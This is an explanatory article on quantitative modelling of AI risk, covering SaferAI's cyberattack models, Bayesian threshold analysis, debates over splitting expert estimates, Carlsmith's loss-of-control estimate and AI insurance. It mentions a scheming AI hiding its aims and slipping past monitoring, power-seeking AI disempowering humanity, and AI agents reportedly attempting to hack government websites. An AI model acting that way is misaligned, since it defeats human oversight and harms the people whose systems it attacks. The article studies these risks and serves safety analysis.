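The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less uplift from AI that could solve harder tasks than from AI that could solve only easier ones. This makes little sense, because the instructions said that the more capable AI could do everything the other could. Totals for the other eight models could therefore be far too low, and only the ransomware model has human estimates for comparison.

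### What the team learned

In seven of the nine models, attackers with late-2025 AI caused more expected harm than attackers without it. The largest proportional increase was for the amateur sending fraudulent emails, since AI already helped with researching victims and writing personal messages. But AI didn't consistently favour either weak or strong attackers.

Expected harm fell in the other two models, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That is possible, but part of the fall came from the method. The original estimates had long upper tails, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

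The team also asked which stages hold attackers back. It measured each stage's share of the difficulty from its chance of success, p:

share of difficulty = −ln(p) / (sum of −ln(p) over all stages)

A stage that always succeeds scores zero. Using the most likely values for attackers without AI, the nine stages total 2.75. Running code contributes 0.69 (25%) and breaking in contributes 0.51 (19%).

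In the team's analysis of the human estimates, attackers without AI found it harder to gain an administrator's powers than to spread through the network. With late-2025 AI the order reversed, because AI helped a good deal with gaining those powers but little with spreading. Breaking in was the second-largest obstacle in both cases but became less important once AI saturated the benchmarks. If this is right, a company that expects attackers to have better AI should worry less about keeping every intruder out and more about limiting how far an intruder can go, for example by dividing its network into separate parts.

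The first reversal is weak evidence, though, because the two stages are so close that a small change in anyone's estimates could swap them. Without AI, the most likely chances were 70% for gaining an administrator's powers and 65% for spreading. Those figures alone would reverse the team's ranking, which presumably reflects the much wider range below the 70%.

BountyBench scores affected the human experts' estimates of harm more than Cybench scores did. This may be because BountyBench's real software flaws are more informative about real attacks than Cybench's competition puzzles, or because the five BountyBench tasks shown to the experts covered a wider range of difficulty. The team couldn't tell which explanation was right. Still, checking how much experts change their estimates between a benchmark's easiest and hardest tasks is a sensible way to find out which benchmarks are worth improving,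 since a benchmark isn't helping experts much if their estimates barely change.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They have since released the code for their simulated experts. They have also announced plans to publish all nine models in full and to apply the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. At the time of that announcement, they had not yet compared the models with real incidents.

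Comparing attacks made with and without AI may become harder. Jackson and colleagues, who include SaferAI staff, report from a workshop of 22 experts that sources differ widely on how much damage incidents cause. Incident databases also rarely record whether the attacker used AI. As more attackers routinely use AI, researchers will have fewer attacks without it to compare against, and may have to run experiments in which some people get AI help and others don't.

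### Has the risk crossed a threshold?

An earlier proposal led by Krystal Jackson, which the workshop paper summarises, focuses on whether a risk has crossed a limit. A regulator that only has to decide whether to order an audit or pause a system's release needs to know this, but it may not need the expected harm in dollars. Jackson and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but a regulator would still have to choose how probable such an event must be before it acts.

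Jackson's approach and SaferAI's models both use Bayesian networks. SaferAI's models follow an attack step by step, while Jackson's approach represents the wider situation, including defences.

Suppose a regulator will act if the yearly chance of a $1 billion AI-assisted attack exceeds 5%. In this invented network, the chance depends on whether AI is capable enough to help with such an attack and whether defences are weak:

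- If AI is capable enough, the chance is 12% with weak defences and 2% with strong ones.
- If it isn't, the chance is 1% either way.

The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is capable enough and a 60% chance that defences are weak. The overall chance of an attack is then 4.5%, just below the limit. After new test results, the regulator raises its estimate for AI capability from 50% to 90%. This takes the overall chance to 7.3%, so the regulator acts. If companies then improve their defences enough to cut the chance of weak defences to 30%, the overall chance falls to 4.6%.

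The example shows how new evidence and better defences can both change the decision. But a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Jackson's network also needs many probabilities, like the Bayesian version of FAIR.

### Adapting reactor methods to AI

Both approaches need someone to decide which dangers to model. Anna Katariina Wisakanto of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and her colleagues try to make that decision more systematic by adapting probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers can list a reactor's parts and the ways each one fails, but there is no comparable list for a general-purpose AI system. Wisakanto's team therefore sorts the system's features into capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, "affordances" (the tools and access that let it act) and the areas of life it could affect.

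Assessors examine each feature and how it combines with others. They consider the dangers of incompetence as well as competence, since an AI system could do harm by giving bad advice about a power station. They trace paths forwards from a feature to possible harms, as in an event tree, and backwards from a harm to its possible causes, as in a fault tree. Murray and colleagues call this approach systematic but potentially overwhelming, because it can produce so many scenarios. SaferAI's team avoided that problem by choosing nine scenarios, which left out most of the possibilities.

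Wisakanto's team estimates the probability of each scenario with a short formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With invented values of 50%, 10% and 4%, the estimated probability is 0.2%. Assessors place it in a broad band, such as 0.1% to 1%, instead of reporting the precise figure, and combine it with a band for severity on a ten-level scale. The true probability could be four times higher and still fall in the same band. Assessors can therefore use a rough estimate without claiming more precision than they can defend, though a small revision can still change the level of a scenario near the edge of a band.

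These bands are about as coarse as those in the US government's 1979 guideline, and they also make it hard to compare similar options. A safeguard that halved the probability from 0.6% to 0.3% might be well worth buying, but it wouldn't change the rating.

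## Does the case for imperfect models hold for AI risk?

The case for imperfect models of AI risk depends on what people use them for. A rough model may be good enough to rank two safeguards but far too crude to show that a system is safe. The case also depends on the danger being modeled, since there are years of records on ransomware attacks but none of losses from an AI system that escaped human control.

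### Splitting the estimate or asking for the total

In 2026 SaferAI presented its nine cyberattack models in an online post. Its team asks experts narrow questions, such as how likely a gang is to break in with a certain AI system's help, and multiplies the answers. In the comments, Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, guessed that it would be more accurate to describe the AI system to security experts and ask them directly how much damage to expect in a year.

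His main complaint was that the formula leaves out factors that could each change the total enormously. Attackers may make many more attempts once an attack becomes profitable. Companies that lose too much money will improve their defences, and governments may step in.

The ransomware model shows how much this could matter. With AI that saturates the benchmarks, its most likely values give about $590 million of harm a year. In one hypothetical response, the losses push small companies to fix known flaws sooner, which halves the gangs' chance of breaking in and lowers the total to $295 million. In another, high profits attract three times as many gangs, which raises the total to almost $1.8 billion, six times the total in the first case. The team's questions about single stages would not reveal either response.

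Jakub Kryś of SaferAI agreed that holding everything else fixed is probably the models' biggest drawback. But he doubted that direct estimates would do better, because each expert would have to work out all these responses in their head. Experts had interpreted even narrow questions differently, so he worried that they would picture quite different situations when asked for a total. The experts had also told the team that narrower questions were easier to think about. And a single total wouldn't show which factor the risk comes from, which is much of what SaferAI wants to know.

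Kryś also said that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. Roger thought this was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. He argued that if experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula themselves. Kryś replied that experts may disagree about the total only because they have different attacks in mind. Both explanations are plausible, and the team has not run the comparison that could tell them apart.

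Kryś supported splitting with a textbook and several studies from 1988 to 1996, but accepted that they are old and may not apply to this kind of model. Other experiments from that period support splitting only for some questions. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported tests in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates. Splitting a quantity into factors and multiplying them improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. For other quantities, it often made the estimates worse.

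The yearly damage from AI-assisted ransomware is large and very uncertain, so this result favours SaferAI. But splitting an estimate works best when people know more about its parts than about the whole. For example, someone with no idea how many nappies a country uses may know roughly how many babies it has and how often a baby needs changing. It is less clear that a security expert knows how an AI system's score on hacking puzzles affects one stage of an attack.

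The way a question is split can also push the answer up or down. In another 1994 paper, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other people estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Listing many separate attacks could inflate the total estimate in the same way. Splitting one attack into many stages could lower the estimate, since people may be reluctant to call any stage almost certain to succeed.

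Ransomware would be a good subject for a direct test. Researchers could ask one group of experts to estimate next year's total ransom payments and another group to estimate the quantities a formula would combine to get that total, then compare both results with the payments that Chainalysis traces. Kryś would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to check the calculated ones, but SaferAI hasn't had the time or the money to pay more experts. A large gap between the two results would be useful even before the real figure was known, because it would suggest that the experts expect something the formula omits.

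### When stages succeed or fail together

SaferAI's models also assume that their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues write in their report on the expert workshop that most current models make this assumption and that it is "rarely justified". AI abilities tend to improve together, so a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success. The table gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds under three assumptions.

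| How the stages are related | Calculation | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5⁵ | 3% |
| Partly linked | (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 | 30% |
| All succeed or all fail | 0.5 | 50% |

In the middle row, the AI system is equally likely to be good at attacks, with a 90% chance of success at every stage, or bad at them, with a 10% chance. The average chance of success at each stage is still 50%. But if an attack gets through the first stage, the AI system is probably good at attacks, so the attack will probably get through the rest too.

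SaferAI's method partly addresses this, because each stage's probability is estimated for attackers who have already got through the earlier stages. In the middle row, an expert who reasons correctly will give the first stage 50%, the second 82%, the third 89% and the last two about 90% each. These multiply to the correct figure of 30%. An expert who forgets to adjust and answers 50% for every stage will produce a figure that is too low by a factor of almost ten.

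Modelling the links between inputs directly requires many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45, each with a possible correlation to estimate. Kryś isn't sure that modelling the correlations would be worthwhile if experts estimated them badly. That is a reason to keep models small, but leaving the correlations out has the same effect as setting them all to zero.

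Roger makes a similar point about safeguards. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI system is scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims from the people who train it. The company also thinks its monitoring would miss a scheming system 5% of the time, so it puts the chance of an undetected schemer at 0.5%. But a scheming system is probably cleverer than the company believed. Something has probably also gone wrong in training, and the same mistake may have weakened the monitoring. If the monitoring would miss such a system 40% of the time, the chance of an undetected schemer is 4%, eight times higher. These percentages are invented, but they show why a company shouldn't multiply the failure rates of two safeguards without considering what could defeat both.

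### Ranking safeguards and finding gaps

An error of this size does little harm to some comparisons. In the five-stage example, a safeguard that halves the chance of success at any one stage also halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds, whether that chance is 3% or 30%. In both cases, it beats a safeguard that cuts the chance of success at one stage by a fifth. But if a successful attack costs $1 million, the better safeguard saves about $16,000 per attempted attack when the stages are independent and $148,000 when they are partly linked. A company could choose between the two safeguards without knowing which figure was right, but it couldn't decide how much to pay for the better one.

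The first aim of SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* is to help security teams prioritise safeguards. The workshop's findings support using models for this purpose. Participants expected the field to need several models built on different assumptions. If two models give very different estimates of total risk but rank three safeguards in the same order, a security team has some reason to trust that order. If the rankings differ, the modellers can look for the assumption responsible.

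Agreement between models is less reassuring when they share a mistake. For example, two models that treat attackers' behaviour as fixed might both overestimate how well backups protect against ransomware.

A model can also show which missing fact would be most useful, even if its estimate of total harm is poor. In the ransomware model without AI, the number of gangs could be anywhere from one to 40. Changing only that figure moves the estimated yearly harm from about $10 million to $410 million. Changing only the gangs' chance of locking the files, which ranges from 60% to 90%, moves it from $77 million to $115 million. A police estimate of the number of gangs would therefore be far more useful than a better test of how well AI systems encrypt files. This method can compare only factors that are in the model, so it can't show the value of studying how defenders respond, which the model leaves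 out.

Researchers can also test some parts of a model by experiment. Jackson and colleagues suggest randomised trials of how much AI helps novice hackers. If experts had predicted that AI would raise the novices' success rate from 20% to 50%, and it rose only to 25%, the modellers would know which input to correct. Such a trial can't show how many criminals will try the attack or how much damage they will do.

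### Limits and certificates

A regulator that enforces a limit needs to know how large a risk is, not just how it ranks against others. The workshop participants warned that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. SaferAI modelled only nine attacks, although it chose ones it considered important.

A lower bound can show that a risk is above a limit, but not that it is below one. Suppose the limit is a 5% yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that causes $1 billion in damage. If the modelled attacks alone add up to 7%, the regulator can act without knowing what the model leaves out. If they add up to 2%, the regulator can't conclude that the risk is below the limit, because the missing attacks might account for more than 3%. Even the 7% might not show that the risk is above the limit, because overestimates for the modelled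 attacks could outweigh the attacks left out.

Current laws require developers to assess such risks but don't specify how. The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. Companies that follow the code agree to model each "systemic risk", a category that includes cyberattacks and loss of control, using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. Companies can express their estimates as probabilities, but can also use a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate".

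California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the bill caps fines at $1 million, even for an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires developers to state a numerical probability.

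That restraint is sensible while nobody can show that such a number is accurate, but it lets a company choose whichever method makes its product look safest. To prevent this, some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk model and outside evaluators to challenge it with their own information. Participants also thought that an organisation that sells services to a developer should not audit it, and that developers should revise a risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, instead of waiting for a fixed date.

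A certificate of safety would require much more, because it would require showing that the total risk, including risks the model leaves out, is below some small figure. Experience can't show this in time. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, there is still a 5% chance of going almost 300 years without one. Developers replace their AI systems every few months, so they will never have that much experience with any of them. Jackson and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because only real outcomes could validate the model, and people are using the model to avoid those outcomes.

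Touzet and colleagues propose firm guarantees against unacceptable events, and probabilities for other risks. The US Navy's submarine programme shows that certification without probabilities can work where inspectors can check each part. An AI company could offer similar evidence for narrow claims, such as that a system in testing has no internet connection. Nobody yet has a comparable inspection for everything a general-purpose system might do once it is connected.

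### Can anyone estimate the chance of catastrophe?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against using such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but no past events are similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike partly from physics, but AI has no comparable theory. The third way is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as feelings expressed in numbers.

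They also reject the reply that some forecasters have excellent records. Forecasters earn those records on questions that resolve fairly soon, such as elections, so the records are little evidence that they can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. Checking that would take thousands of forecasts about rare events.

A project by the Forecasting Research Institute gives them some support. It brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because of how the participants were chosen, this gap doesn't represent the spread among all experts. But long discussion did little to close it, and much of the disagreement came down to the participants' general views of the world.

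Suppose a safety measure would remove one-hundredth of the risk, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $10 trillion. The measure is worth $20 billion if the risk is 20% and $120 million if it is 0.12%. At a cost of $1 billion, it is worth buying only if the higher estimate is right, but at $100 million it is worth buying on either estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that, like the $100 million measure, make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

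Defenders of numerical estimates argue that the numbers help people find out why they disagree. This is a better argument than the usual reply, that rejecting the $1 billion measure also implies a view of the odds, because that reply doesn't make anyone's estimate reliable. The forecasting project asked participants which events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and survive without human help. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. This is disappointing, but without probabilities nobody could have known how little they expected that evidence to matter.

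Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker for ransomware. Criminals carry out thousands of attacks a year, victims' payments leave traces, and next year's attacks will probably resemble this year's in many ways. An analyst still has to guess how much AI will change the attacks, but can start from data on past ones.

### Loss of control

People have tried to build similar models for loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave a probability for each step leading to that outcome, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

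| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| They end up permanently disempowering humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

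The six figures multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. Small disagreements about the figures change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures and raising the last to 100% increases the original 5% to about 13%, while subtracting ten points from all six lowers it to under 2%. No past cases can show which set of figures is best. The model still helps people find the step they disagree about, which was one of the benefits Kryś claimed for SaferAI's models.

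Smaller incidents are the closest thing to a record of AI risk. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists several from recent months. The evaluator Transluce reported that AI agents had made crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives in May and June 2026. It suspected that the agents were OpenAI's but was not confident. OpenAI found that its own agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. Critics of the industry blame many such events on companies' poor security.

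An analyst can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe just by counting these incidents. People found some of them only by looking months later, so nobody knows how many others there were. None of the listed attempts shows what would have happened next, either. The NRC handles this problem for reactors by estimating the chance that each serious mishap would have gone on to damage the core. It can do this because it knows which pumps and valves were still working. To do the same for the attempt on the Canadian website, an analyst would have to know what the agents would have done with access and what would have stopped them.

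Kryś accepts that loss of control is very different from a reactor accident, and says SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to it. Roger goes further and expects decisions about the most advanced AI to resemble decisions in wartime, when generals face opponents who adapt, systems that nobody fully understands, and no option that is clearly safe. Roger notes that wartime planners were often wrong. American admirals, for example, took months of war to learn how well convoys protected merchant ships from submarines. Roger suggests that AI companies' risk reports should spend less effort on detailed estimates of how well safeguards work, and should explain how much the company will learn from experience before a mistake becomes irreversible.

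A useful test of whether the case for imperfect models applies is whether people can correct a model after it fails. Cyber insurers set prices too low, lost money on ransomware and then corrected their prices. Nuclear regulators learned from Three Mile Island, where the containment held. People could probably correct a bad estimate of AI-assisted fraud in the same way, but not a bad estimate of a permanent loss of control, so they can't defend a rough first model of that risk by promising to improve it after it fails.

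### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurers have to decide how to handle AI losses before they have good data. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND studied insurers' filings with US regulators for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026. Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026) reports that they found three approaches.

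Some insurers exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI, though RAND has no data on how many insurers use them. The insurer Berkley filed an exclusion so broad that it would apply to a lawsuit against an executive who exaggerated what the company's AI could do. Other insurers sell cover for AI losses, including Munich Re, which insures against AI systems that perform worse than promised or produce false statements. Most insurers' policies don't mention AI at all, so customers may be covered, but there is a good chance of a dispute.

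The available records point insurers to different kinds of loss. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI that RAND examined, 60% concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. But 84% of 713 recorded incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people). An insurer that set its prices from the lawsuits would prepare for copyright claims against developers, and one that used the incidents would prepare for fraud and damaged reputations, but neither would have a catastrophe in its data.

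AI also creates accumulation risk, because many companies rely on the same few AI models and a fault in one could harm them all. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber catastrophes, has sorted possible AI events into six families, and RAND describes five ways in which losses could build up. In one of RAND's five, a court ruling suddenly makes a common use of AI unlawful and exposes many companies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 300 such companies for up to $2 million a year each, under policies that pay for acts committed in the year of cover. If the ruling reaches back three years, the insurer could owe $1.8 billion, three times the most it expected to pay for any one year.

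Legal scholars disagree about what the history of cyber insurance implies for AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a thriving business. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance mostly didn't make customers safer. Insurers lacked data on incidents, relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and didn't know which safeguards worked best. Lawyers hired after a breach sometimes kept the details out of written reports, so insurers couldn't learn from their own claims.

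Both views can be right, since an insurer can make money from a risk without reducing it. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide, than with AI agents that send money to the wrong account or help someone write malware. They favour laws that require companies to report incidents, and argue that the US could have had mandatory reporting of cyber incidents 20 years earlier if it hadn't left the job to insurers.

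Adam Shostack predicts in *AI Insurance Won't Save You* (Shostack + Friends Blog) that no customer will ever receive a payout for an AI loss. Cyber insurance is a poor precedent for this prediction, because Shostack also says that mispriced policies drained insurers' reserves, which means they paid claims. Trout (2026) is more hopeful about insurers' role in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining it.

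CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that many businesses can't take on activities they can't insure. It cites a 2025 analysis by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability and had problems with five more. "Retreat" may be too strong a word, because most policies don't mention AI and nobody knows how many insurers have adopted the new exclusions.

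Anthropic warned investors in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in such filings, so the warning isn't an estimate of how likely the incident is. Anthropic also disclosed that it has promised to cover some losses for others without limit, and that its insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

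An insurer that distrusts its model of AI catastrophe can cap its payments or exclude the risk, and it will survive even if the model is wrong. The loss then falls on the AI company, its customers or the public. A government can't exclude the risk in the same way, so it still has to decide which safeguards to require.
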